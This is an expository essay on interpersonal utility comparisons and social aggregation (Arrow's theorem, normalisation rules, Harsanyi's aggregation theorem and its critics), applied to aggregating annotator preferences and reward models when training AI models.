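|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinal utility) | a separate increasing function for each person | Ana prefers A to B |
| Nothing (cardinal utility) | aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ, with separate aᵢ and bᵢ for each person | Chloe's step from A to B is 19 times her step from B to C |
| Levels | one increasing function for everyone | Under A, Ben is better off than Chloe |
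| Units | aᵢ + b·uᵢ, with a separate aᵢ for each person and one b for all | Chloe gains more from B than Ana loses |
| Levels and units | a + b·u, with one a and one b for all | both of the last two |

If only units are comparable, we may add 60 to each of Chloe's ratings. B still has the higher sum, but the lowest rating is now 60 under A and 55 under B, so maximin switches to A. If only levels are comparable, we may square everyone's ratings and divide by 100. Maximin still selects B, whose lowest rating is now about 30, but B's total drops to about 151 and A now has the higher sum. To use the sum, a designer therefore needs to know how Chloe's gains compare with Ana's losses, but not which of them is better off.

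### Arrow's theorem and the ways out of it

Arrow's theorem, which assumes no such comparisons, places four conditions on a rule for ranking options for society: universal domain, weak Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives (the social ranking of two options depends only on how people evaluate those two) and non-dictatorship. List restates these conditions for rules that start from people's utility functions, and adds that the social ranking must not change when we rescale the utilities without losing information. If utilities are ordinal and not comparable between people, no rule can meet all these requirements and also rank three or more options completely and consistently.

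Majority voting can fail to rank the policies consistently. Suppose Ana ranks them A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Then a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Adding up people's ratings avoids this problem, but it violates the rescaling requirement, because multiplying Chloe's ratings by k can change the winner.

Cardinal utilities don't avoid Arrow's theorem unless they are also comparable between people. Independence requires the rule to rank any two options using only people's utilities for those two. The lottery questions put Chloe's utility for B at 95, with A at 0, but changing the zero and unit of her interval scale can turn these into 0 and 40, or any other two numbers in the same order. For a single pair, then, we can learn only which option she prefers from her cardinal utilities.

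Comparisons between people do open ways out. If levels are comparable, maximin meets all of Arrow's conditions. If units are comparable, the sum does. List adds a less familiar possibility, in which the only shared information is a zero line, such as the boundary between a life with more pleasure than pain and one with more pain than pleasure. We could then rank options by how many people they leave above the line and let Ana break ties. This satisfies every condition, since Ana loses whenever the numbers are against her. It is hardly a fair rule, so meeting Arrow's conditions is no guarantee that a rule is a good one. (Another way out is to give up one of the conditions, as many voting systems give up independence.)

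### Rough comparisons

Sen thought it was a mistake to treat comparison as all or nothing, as most of the argument so far has done. He asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can confidently answer no without knowing how to compare two Romans who lost similar houses.

Sen represented this by allowing a range of weights. Let wᵢ be the weight on person i's utility. Option x is better than y if

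w₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + wₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0

for every set of weights in the permitted range. If the range includes all positive weights, this is just the Pareto criterion. If it includes only one set, every pair of options has a definite ranking. Ranges in between rank some pairs and leave others open.

Suppose each person's weight in the example could be anything from half to double the value in the table. B compares least favourably with C when Ana and Ben have a weight of ½ and Chloe has a weight of 2. Even then, Ana and Ben together gain 55 from B, while Chloe loses 10. B is therefore better than C for all weights in this range, although the Pareto criterion couldn't rank them. The range doesn't settle whether A or B is better, because even a small reduction in Chloe's weight puts A ahead.

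Pivato's model starts from a ranking rather than utility numbers. It ranks pairs, each made up of a psychology and a set of physical circumstances, and leaves some pairs unranked against each other. Within one psychology, the ranking follows that person's own preferences. Between two psychologies, it requires only that, whatever situation one person is in, there are some circumstances, possibly extreme, in which the other would be at least as well off, and some in which she would be no better off. In Pivato's example, Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, and nearly any account of welfare would put Zara ahead. If they lived in similar circumstances, the model could leave them unranked. Comparisons this crude are enough to support a decision to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

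Pivato offers two interpretations of the gaps in such a ranking. There may be a true answer that we don't know, or there may be no answer. If there is no answer, a system that can't rank A and B does nothing wrong by choosing either. If there is an unknown answer, the system could assign probabilities to k and choose the policy with the highest expected total, but the choice can depend on whose points are used as the unit, so someone must pick the unit first. Suppose k is equally likely to be ½ or 2. Measured in Ana's points, Chloe's ratings are multiplied by 1.25 on average, and B wins by 228.75 to 200. Measured in Chloe's points, Ana's and Ben's ratings are multiplied by 1.25 on average, and A wins by 250 to 232.5.

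Narrowing the range avoids this difficulty, because a policy that wins at every permitted k wins in anyone's units. The upper limit of 22 is easy to defend, since nothing about Chloe suggests that she feels things 22 times as strongly as Ana and Ben. The lower limit of 0.95 is too close to 1 to establish from impressions of the three people's temperaments, but facts about the policies might establish it. Suppose the assistant would barely work in Chloe's language under A, while under C it would only be slower for Ana and Ben. Chloe's full scale then covers the difference between having a working assistant and not having one, while theirs covers an inconvenience. Anyone who accepts that the first difference matters more will put k above 1, and B then has the highest total whether k is 2 or 10.

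## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

A designer with three users can look at what each policy would do to Chloe before deciding how much weight to give a point on her scale, but this is impractical with thousands of annotators. Designers then use a normalisation, a fixed rule that puts everyone's utilities on one scale. The rule determines k, the number by which we multiply Chloe's ratings before adding them to Ana's and Ben's. Policy A has the highest total if k is below about 0.95, and policy B does if k is between 0.95 and 22. Choosing a normalisation therefore means taking a view on whose gains are large, even when it looks like routine data cleaning.

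### Range, variance and unit sum

Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. Equal-variance normalisation subtracts a person's average rating from each of her ratings and divides by their standard deviation, so that everyone's ratings have the same spread. Unit-sum normalisation sets the worst option to 0 and scales the ratings so that they add up to 1. Applied to the original ratings, the rules give these totals:

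| Rule | A | B | C | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 2.00 | 2.05 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Equal variance | 0.95 | 0.82 | −1.77 | 0.89 |
| Unit sum | 1.29 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

B wins under the range rule, and A wins under the other two.

The range rule counts going from a person's worst option to their best as worth the same for everybody. If the assistant would barely work in Chloe's language under A but would only be slower for Ana and Ben under C, the rule counts Chloe's loss of a usable assistant as equal to Ana's or Ben's loss of speed. Hausman thought that anyone who defines welfare as preference satisfaction must accept that such losses are equal. Someone who rejects that definition can still defend the rule as a fair way to share influence, because nobody gets a larger say by feeling more strongly. That is a good reason to use it in an election, but the total then measures support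 for a policy and may be a poor guide to welfare.

Equal variance lowers k because Chloe's ratings lie near the two ends of her scale. Their standard deviation is 46.0, compared with 40.9 for Ana's, so each of her points shrinks more. Unit sum lowers k further because Chloe likes two of the three policies and splits her total between them, while Ana and Ben give most of theirs to A. Neither fact shows whether Chloe would gain more from B than Ana and Ben would lose.

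If A and B were the only policies, all three rules would amount to a majority vote. Each person's preferred policy would get the same high score and the other policy the same low score, so A would win by two to one. Chloe's gap of 95 points would count the same as Ana's gap of 45.

### How an unchosen option changes the result

Now add a policy D, which Ana and Ben rate at 0 and Chloe rates at −100. Nobody's ratings of the other policies change. Ana's and Ben's normalised ratings under the range rule also stay the same, but Chloe's scale is now 200 points long. Her rating of A becomes 0.5 and her rating of B becomes 0.975. The totals are

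A: 2.50, B: 2.075, C: 1.00, D: 0.

A now beats B, although D comes last and nobody would choose it. Chloe's gain from moving from A to B has halved on the common scale because D gives her a worse option for comparison. This violates Arrow's independence condition, since the order of A and B depends on how people rate D.

The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who gave the standard defence of range normalisation in 1999, accepted this violation. They called the rule relative utilitarianism and derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. In place of independence, they required only that removing a redundant option leave the ranking of the others unchanged. An option is redundant if some lottery over the remaining options is as good as the option itself for every member of the group. D isn't redundant, because Chloe thinks it worse than any lottery over A, B and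 C.

The reversal is defensible only if everybody's full range is worth the same and the list of options is complete. If everybody's range is worth the same, learning that Chloe's is twice as long as we thought should make us value each of her points half as much. An organ-allocation program may have a definite list of options, but a chat assistant can output any text, and one can always imagine a worse reply. Chloe's influence over ordinary replies would then depend on how terrible a reply the designer had thought to include.

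Equal variance also depends on which options are listed, and even on whether one is listed twice. If the designer lists C twice, perhaps because two versions differ only in their wording, Ana's standard deviation rises to 41.9 and Chloe's falls to 42.6. That raises k to 0.98, and B wins. Duplicates don't affect the range rule, but it uses only each person's two extreme options, so a single badly measured extreme can distort the scaled utilities of all the options in between.

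### Money and the compensation tests

Money seems to avoid these problems, because a pound is the same object whoever holds it and whatever else is on the list. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have an income of £20,000 and would pay £2 per rating point. Chloe would pay up to £190 to move from A to B, while Ana and Ben would each need £90 to accept the move. The move passes Kaldor's compensation test, because Chloe could compensate the other two and still be £10 better off.

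If Chloe pays Ana and Ben £92 each, all three end up better off than under A, and no comparison of their welfare is needed. But the test requires only that she could pay. If she keeps the money, Ana and Ben lose, and anyone who still calls the switch an improvement has to judge that Chloe's £190 gain outweighs their combined £180 loss. That judgement compares people's welfare, which the test was supposed to avoid. Hicks hoped that gains and losses would even out over many decisions, so that nearly everyone would benefit in the long run. This is less likely if the same people can never afford to pay much.

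The amount that someone would pay for a small improvement is roughly

gain in utility / λ,

where λ is the utility she would get from one more pound. A rich person will pay more for the same gain because her λ is usually lower. Suppose Ana and Ben now have £40,000 each and would pay £4 per point. They feel exactly as they did before about the policies, but they would need £360 between them to accept B, and Chloe can still offer only £190. The switch now fails the test. Adding up pounds has set k at 0.5, because Ana and Ben are twice as rich. If utility is the logarithm of income, as this example assumes, everyone's weight is proportional to income.

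In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found a further problem with the test. Suppose one plan gives Ana two hours of tutoring and Chloe one hour of translation. Another gives Ana one hour of tutoring and Chloe two hours of translation. Each would prefer an hour of each service to two hours of one.

Under the translation-heavy plan, Chloe could give Ana an hour of translation. Ana would then have one hour of each service, which she prefers to two hours of tutoring, and Chloe would still have one hour of translation, as she does under the tutoring-heavy plan. The move to the translation-heavy plan therefore passes the test, since it could benefit Ana without hurting Chloe. But the move back also passes. Under the tutoring-heavy plan, Ana could give Chloe an hour of tutoring, which would leave Chloe with one hour of each service and Ana no worse off than under the translation-heavy plan.

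The reversal occurs because the test compares a distribution people could reach under one plan with the distribution they would actually have under the other. Scitovsky proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. This prevents reversals between two plans but leaves the tutoring and translation plans unranked. W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that the double test can still produce a cycle among several options.

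### Just-noticeable differences

Another possible unit is the smallest difference a person can notice. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed as a first principle that a just-noticeable increase in pleasure should count equally for everyone. The Bradley–Terry model, which measures intensity by how reliably people choose, leads to the same unit if a developer assumes that everybody has the same choice precision β.

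Choice frequencies reveal only the product of β and a utility difference. Suppose we call a difference just noticeable if a person picks the better option three times out of four. In the model this happens when

β × difference = log 3 ≈ 1.10.

If β is 0.05 per rating point, a just-noticeable difference is about 22 points. Ana's loss from moving from A to B is then about two such differences, and Chloe's gain is a little over four. A developer who estimates each person's utilities separately, assumes β is the same for everyone, and adds the utilities up is counting just-noticeable differences.

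The trouble is that people may be decisive for reasons unrelated to how much they gain. Suppose the ratings in the table measure welfare correctly, but Ana and Ben choose twice as reliably as Chloe, with a β of 0.1 against her 0.05. The developer doesn't know this and attributes the difference to their utilities. On his scale the totals are

A: 20, B: 15.75, C: 5,

and A wins. Ana and Ben count for twice as much per point because they are more consistent. Even a β of 0.053 would have been enough to change the winner. They might have read the policies more carefully, or read them in their first language, or had more practice at this kind of task.

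Yew-Kwang Ng gave the best-known argument for Edgeworth's unit in 1975. Suppose half of a group would notice an improvement and the other half would notice no change. It seems hard to deny that the group as a whole is better off. Ng showed that if we accept this principle for every such change, we have to give just-noticeable differences equal weight. But the principle also covers changes that make the other half worse off by too little for any of them to notice. It counts these changes as improvements even if the people who lose would suffer more per noticeable step, so someone who doubts that a noticeable step is equally large for everyone will reject the principle in these cases. Edgeworth's and Ng's unit also concerns differences in how good people feel, whereas an annotator's β largely reflects how well she can judge a text.

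*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for selecting among a language model's candidate replies, is an example of how easily the assumption enters. To explain how their analysis could use pairwise comparisons, the researchers give each annotator a separate utility function but divide every annotator's utility differences by the same noise parameter. Sharing the parameter looks like a statistical simplification, but it also determines how much each annotator counts if one then averages the resulting scores.

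### Normalisation in trained systems

Whitfill and Slocum combine two of these rules, money and equal variance, by dividing each annotator's stated sums by that annotator's standard deviation. They justify the division with a theorem that multiplying all of a person's rewards by a positive number doesn't change her ranking of models. This is true for one person, but when developers pool several annotators' sums, multiplying each annotator's sums by a different number changes how much each of them counts.

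Whitfill and Slocum can reply that they aren't combining different people's preferences. They say in a footnote that they want to satisfy the developer's preference, so the annotators provide evidence about it. On that view, an annotator who names sums twice as large as everyone else's probably just names larger sums for equally strong preferences, and dividing by the standard deviation corrects for this. If the annotators instead represent users, dividing could erase a real difference, because a person who cares twice as much about good replies would count no more than anyone else.

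The correction also depends on which replies each annotator judges. If Ana saw mostly typos and Chloe saw mostly medical errors, the correction would make a typical typo count as much as a typical medical error. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every annotator the same spread whether or not they care equally, so the shape of the pooled data can't show that the scaling is right. Whitfill and Slocum nevertheless observe that the pooled sums have a single peak and thin tails after normalisation, and take this as a sign that the scaling causes no problems overall.

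In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) learn what people want from a system that allocates donor hearts. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare hypothetical outcomes for the whole system, using about 40 comparisons per person. From the answers they estimated how much weight each participant gave to six objectives, and then averaged the weights:

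| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels (less is better) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

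The reported weights add up to 1. Since each objective runs from 0 to 1, this is a form of range normalisation. It assumes that moving from the worst to the best result on all six objectives is worth the same to every participant.

The algorithm that estimates the weights also uses a scale on which their squares add up to 1. Both scales rank outcomes the same way for a single participant, but the choice between them would affect an average across participants. Suppose one person cares only about life years, and another cares equally about life years and waiting-list survival. If each person's weights add up to 1, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25. If the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, the averages are 0.71 and 0.29 after rescaling to add up to 1, because the person with two concerns counts for more.

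Zilberstein and colleagues describe the mean as one of many ways to combine the weights, and also as a way to maximise welfare. Taking the mean maximises welfare only if the participants' scales are comparable. The participants were also judging what the system should achieve, so their answers may not show how much any outcome would benefit them. Counting the 26 participants equally is easier to defend as giving each an equal vote on a public policy than as measuring their gains.

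Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy on the average weights and tested it in a simulation based on American data from April to December 2019. It achieved 95 per cent of the score of an optimal policy with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current American policy. Its advantage probably doesn't depend much on how they combined the weights, because it did better than the current policy on five of the six objectives and worse only on distance. It raised life years per donor from 4.53 to 10.10.

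The comparison with a simpler policy, which always chose the patient predicted to gain the most life years, is more sensitive to the choice of average. The simpler policy scored 0.430 against 0.441. It did slightly better on life years and the overall transplant rate but worse for both disadvantaged groups, so a different average could reverse the order. Participants who cared mainly about waiting-list survival had little influence on this choice, whatever their nominal weight, because survival was 87.4 per cent under both policies.

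Zou and colleagues apply the equal-variance rule to reward models instead of people. Their method can score the candidate replies to a prompt with several reward models, whose scales may differ. For each prompt, they subtract each model's average score across the candidates and divide by its standard deviation. Some adjustment of this kind is sensible because the level and unit of a reward model's scores are arbitrary. But if the models represent groups of users, the adjustment assumes that all groups have equal stakes in every prompt.

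They combine the standardised scores v₁, …, v_M with a soft minimum,

−(1/γ) · log((exp(−γv₁) + … + exp(−γv_M))/M),

which is close to the average when γ is small and approaches the lowest score as γ grows. If three reward models gave A, B and C the ratings in the table, the average of the standardised scores would favour A. At γ = 1, the soft minimum is 0.24 for B and −0.45 for A, so B wins. The combining rule can thus reverse the effect of the normalisation, and a designer needs to look at both.

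Standardising within each prompt also makes trivial and serious prompts look alike. It stretches the small score differences between almost equally good replies to the same spread as the differences between a safe and a dangerous reply. This needn't affect the choice among replies to one prompt, but it matters in a version of the method that rejects replies whose scores vary too much. That version uses the same limit for every prompt, so a harmless variation can exceed it as easily as a serious one.

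### A theorem about common units

In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that we seem to have no "outside thing" that two people could both measure in order to relate their units of utility. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to supply one. They define a unit by a kind of change that one could make to any state of society, in larger or smaller amounts. Let φₜ(x) be state x after a change of size t, where a change of size 2 followed by one of size 3 has the same result as one of size 5. A person's utility is in this unit if

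u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible t. Several people's utilities are comparable, on this definition, if the same kind of change satisfies the equation for all of them. For example, if an extra pound always raises everyone's utility by exactly 1, the change can be a gift of t pounds to each person.

Their theorem concerns a planner who ranks states using people's utilities and treats the units of those utilities, but not their levels, as comparable between people. She also accepts Arrow's independence condition and the version of the Pareto criterion in which somebody gains and nobody loses, and her ranking doesn't depend on which person has which utility function. Under these conditions, she must rank states by the sum of utilities.

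Several earlier theories are sums of this kind that differ only in their unit. In lotteries over money prizes, everyone agrees which prize is best and which is worst. If the unit is a fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, everyone's utilities have the same range, and their sum is Dhillon and Mertens's relative utilitarianism. If the unit is another fixed shift that everyone welcomes, the result is a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which Harsanyi defended.

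The unit can also be a proportional increase in the probabilities of all prizes except the worst. Each person's comparable utility is then the logarithm of the distance above the worst prize. Adding these logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the distances, which is Nash's product. Caradonna and Raines prove that, for sufficiently varied groups, the only possible units are fixed shifts, proportional increases and mixtures of the two.

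Ana, Ben and Chloe don't agree on a best or worst policy, but they have common units. In a lottery over A, B and C, we can move ten percentage points of probability to B, taking some from A and the rest from C. All three gain if between 5 and 55 per cent of the moved probability comes from A. If we use this change as the unit, it has to count equally for each of them, so k is Ana's gain in rating points divided by Chloe's.

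| Share taken from A | Gain to Ana and to Ben | Gain to Chloe | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.11 | A |
| 30 per cent | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | B |
| 7 per cent | 4.8 | 0.2 | 24 | C |

Each row meets the definition of comparable utility, and each leads to a different policy. By varying the share, a designer can get any positive value of k. The theorem justifies adding utilities once he has a unit, but it doesn't justify picking one row over another. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that choosing among units requires further economic or ethical considerations, and they don't claim that comparable utilities reflect what people feel. Like a sum of money, a shift in probability is objective, but two people can benefit from the same shift to different degrees.

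The definition is more useful for ruling things out. If B didn't exist, any shift of probability that helped Ana would hurt Chloe, and they would have no common unit. Some familiar ways of adding up welfare also lack a common unit. In an example with three households, Caradonna and Raines compare a tax on one good with a tax on another that raises the same revenue. They first measure each household's welfare by the money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is. The losses total 1.55 under the first tax and 1.31 under the second, which favours the second. But by their definition, these money measures can't all be in one unit.

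If the unit is instead a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, the loss is 0.65 from taxing the first good and 0.88 from taxing the second, so taxing the first is better. One household has twice the income of the others and spends 80 per cent of it on the first good, so its losses weigh more heavily when we add up money. The proportional unit removes that extra weight because it counts a 1 per cent rise in consumption equally for rich and poor households. That is a reasonable ethical assumption, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

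## Adding welfare up: Harsanyi's argument for the sum and its rivals

A designer who trusts the numbers in the table still needs a reason to add them up. Bentham recommended the sum, but neither he nor John Stuart Mill explained why it was better than a rule that favours the worst off. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi tried to supply the missing argument. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe his claim as a modern foundation for the old utilitarian doctrine, based on preferences. His premises concern choices under risk, and none of them involves addition.

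### The aggregation theorem

The theorem in Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, has three premises in its usual modern form:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The group's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group ranks it at least as high. If someone also strictly prefers it, the group ranks it higher. (Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.)

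It follows that the group ranks options by the expected value of

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where every weight wᵢ is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs only a few steps. Take just Ana and Chloe, and put each one's utility on a scale from 0 for her worst outcome to 1 for her best. Let W(a, c) be the group's utility when Ana has a and Chloe has c, with W(0, 0) set at 0. Now compare two coin tosses. One leads to (a, c) or (0, 0), and the other leads to (a, 0) or (0, c). In both, Ana has an even chance of a or 0, and Chloe has an even chance of c or 0. Neither of them minds which coin we toss, so by the third premise the group doesn't either. By the second premise, the two tosses have the same expected W, which gives

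W(a, c) = W(a, 0) + W(0, c).

Ana is also indifferent between a for certain and a lottery that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. If Chloe stays at 0 throughout, the group must be indifferent too, so W(a, 0) = a · W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Chloe, and therefore

W(a, c) = a · W(1, 0) + c · W(0, 1).

Most of the argument's ethical content is in its comparison of the two coin tosses. In the first, Ana and Chloe win or lose together, while in the second, one wins and the other loses. Anyone who cares about equality may prefer the first, but the premises rule out that preference.

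Ana's weight is W(1, 0), the value to the group of Ana having her best outcome while Chloe has her worst. The theorem doesn't determine this number. A designer can satisfy all three premises and give Chloe half of Ana's weight, which leads to choosing A, or double, which leads to choosing B. Harsanyi thought that a rational person must at least act as if he compared people's utilities, much as a rational gambler must act as if he assigned probabilities. That may be true, but it doesn't help the designer decide which comparison to make.

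The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ana can occur together with any outcome for Chloe, an assumption Harsanyi left unstated for decades. The theorem holds without it, but the weights may not be unique. For example, Ana and Ben rate every policy in the table identically, so giving them weights of 1.5 and 0.5 ranks the policies the same way as giving them weights of 1 and 1.

A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to an AI that acts for all of humanity. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.) It concludes that an AI that doesn't maximise a weighted sum can make choices that are bad for everyone. Suppose the assistant can either toss a coin between A and C or adopt a policy E that Ana, Ben and Chloe all rate at 40.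 The toss gives each person an expected rating of 50, so all three prefer it. An assistant that scores final outcomes by maximin gives 0 to both A and C and 40 to E, so it picks E against everyone's wishes. One commenter replied that anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can ask which premise is wrong, and critics have found reasons to doubt each of Harsanyi's premises.

### The impartial observer

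Harsanyi had published a different argument in 1953. In it, the observer who imagines living as Ana or as Chloe has an equal chance of becoming each member of the group, and she ranks outcomes by the average of her extended utilities V(person, option). The equal chances provide the equal weights that the aggregation theorem lacks, but V still varies from one observer to another.

John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he concluded that they would follow maximin, the rule of making the worst-off position as good as possible. Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by this rule. Someone offered a much better job in another city would have to refuse it if taking it required a flight, because the plane might crash. Rawls answered that he meant maximin only for a single choice of a society's basic institutions, made by people with no basis for estimating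 probabilities. This answer gives little support to maximin for an assistant, since its developers can revise a policy next month and know roughly how many users each version would help.

### Whether lottery utility measures welfare

The premises concern u, the utility that describes a person's choices between lotteries. In the 1970s Amartya Sen objected that it need not measure welfare, and the economist John Weymark later made the objection precise. Suppose each person's welfare is u²/100. Their preferences between lotteries stay the same, because u still describes them. But B now gives Ana and Ben 30.25 units of welfare each and Chloe 90.25, so the welfare totals are

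A: 200, B: 150.75, C: 100.

In this version of the example, all three people are cautious about their own welfare. Ana values 30.25 units for certain as much as a 55 per cent chance of 100, which averages 55. A has the most welfare, but B still has the highest sum of utilities. Since utility u is ten times the square root of welfare, a designer who adds up utilities gives more weight to a unit of welfare when it goes to someone who has little. Philosophers call that view prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism.

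Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but still think the theorem is important, because it links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk. They add a principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Everyone's utility must then be the same function of welfare, apart from a constant. The result is utilitarianism if that function is a straight line, and prioritarianism if it flattens as welfare rises, as the square root does.

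A utilitarian therefore has to argue that people should be neutral about risks to their welfare. This is hard to believe at first, because it implies that a good life for certain is no better than an even chance of doubling that welfare or losing all of it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that if everyone must share one attitude to risk, neutrality stands out because it is symmetric. But people could just as well all be mildly cautious. Requiring neutrality also causes a problem for a designer who measures utility by asking people about lotteries. If Ana avoids risk and Ben seeks it, their answers reflect different functions of welfare, and the designer must either correct the answers or give up impartiality.

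Harsanyi never fully engaged with the objection. He replied that Sen would use the same utilities to evaluate policies and merely refuse to call them welfare, which he considered an elaborate camouflage. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that Harsanyi had good reason to be puzzled by it. Before decision theory, people had no settled way to say that one difference in welfare was twice as large as another. If several scales fit what they meant by welfare equally well, there was no precise quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility, and he could reasonably choose the lottery scale.

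Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the analogy of two people moving boxes in a warehouse. The two movers can agree on which box is bigger without having a settled meaning for "twice the size", which could refer to height or volume. Welfare also has several candidate scales. In a time trade-off, a person judges how long in one state is worth a shorter period in a better one. If Chloe considers 100 weeks under B as good as 89 weeks under C followed by 11 under A, B scores 89 for her on this method, compared with 95 from her lottery choices. If B scores 55 for both Ana and Ben on either method, its total is 199 on the time scale and 205 on the lottery scale, so whether A or B has the higher total depends on the method.

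Greaves's argument shows that Harsanyi was not confused on this point, but it doesn't give a designer a reason to prefer the lottery scale. The time scale also requires an assumption, that the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare of its parts. The lottery scale has the advantage that a trained system needs some way of weighing risks for people anyway, because it is always uncertain about the results of its actions.

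Other replies add assumptions to the theorem. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start with an independent utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and show that an observer who meets the theorem's conditions must rank social states by a weighted version of the same sum. Any such proof has to connect welfare with risk, because the example with u²/100 satisfies all of Harsanyi's own premises. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but he doesn't think it settles the matter in Harsanyi's favour.

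### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. Suppose the assistant can give one free hour with a human tutor to either Ana or Ben, who would benefit equally. If the two outcomes are equally good, the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin is as good as giving the hour to Ana. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a chance.

A designer can partly accommodate this view without giving up the axiom, which allows a system to toss a coin between equally good options but not to treat the toss as an improvement. Someone who would sacrifice five minutes of the tutor's hour to hold a fair toss rejects the axiom.

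Harsanyi doubted that randomising made an allocation any fairer. He added that even if it did, a coin toss would be unnecessary, because the lottery of birth had already given everyone an equal chance of being in each position. This second argument justifies too much, since it would also excuse an official who always gave the hour to his cousin.

A better reply, associated with Broome, is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss is different from never having had a chance, and if never having had a chance is worse for Ben, his utility should be lower in that outcome. The toss can then be better without violating independence. But the more of the procedure one includes in the description of an outcome, the harder the axiom is to violate, and so the less informative it becomes.

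The comments on the forum post include a case with more at stake. One agent wants 90 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants the same for staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. A joint AI that leaves neither worse off in expectation has to prefer an even lottery to either certain outcome, which an expected-utility maximiser can't do. One suggestion was to toss a coin first and then build an AI that pursues the winner's goal. Such an AI satisfies the axioms, but only because the agents made the fair choice themselves before building it.

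### Agreement that rests on different beliefs

The third premise, the Pareto principle, can fail when people disagree about the facts, even though it seems the hardest to deny. Suppose Ana and Chloe can share the assistant, which each rates at 80, or bet on the weather for sole use of it. Ana wins if next summer is hotter than the last, and otherwise Chloe does. The winner's rating would be 100 and the loser's 0. Ana is 90 per cent sure that the summer will be hotter, and Chloe is 90 per cent sure that it won't be. Each expects a rating of 90 from the bet and prefers it to sharing, so by the Pareto principle the group should bet. But the bet is certain to produce a total rating of 100, compared with 160 from sharing.

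The economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity. Ana and Chloe agree about the bet only because they disagree about the weather. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that everybody accepts the same probabilities. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) summarises Mongin's results from the 1990s, which show that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a group's ranking cannot in general satisfy the Pareto principle and also maximise expected utility on a single set of beliefs.

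One way out is to apply the Pareto principle only where people agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued in 1998 that people's beliefs about the world deserve less deference than their tastes, on which they have the last word. On this view, the assistant should take utilities from Ana and Chloe and probabilities from the best available evidence. That is sensible when the system forecasts better than its users.

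Tastes are difficult to separate from beliefs in ordinary preference data, because a comparison reflects both. An annotator who prefers an answer that recommends a vitamin may value health as everyone else does but believe that the vitamin works. If developers pool her choice with the others, her belief enters the objective as if it were part of what she wants.

### Approximate sums and equal weights

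No learned objective will satisfy the Pareto principle exactly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if the violations are small, the group's utility is still close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose that whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y, the group's utility for x is at most ε below its utility for y. Then some weighted sum with nonnegative weights, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of the group's utility for every option.

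This is reassuring when options are far apart. But if ε is 6 rating points, the group's utility can differ from the sum by 3 points for each policy. B could then score 202 and A 203, reversing their order. The result also relaxes only the Pareto principle. The group's ranking must still satisfy the expected-utility axioms exactly, and the weights can still be anything.

Peitler and Schlag do derive the weights. They begin with an example of five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them have 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four have 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five prefer x, and Arrow's independence condition prevents a planner from using any other option to show how little the four would gain. Peitler and Schlag relax this condition and keep expected utility, the Pareto principle and anonymity, which requires that people's names make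 no difference. From these they derive the unweighted sum of range-normalised utilities.

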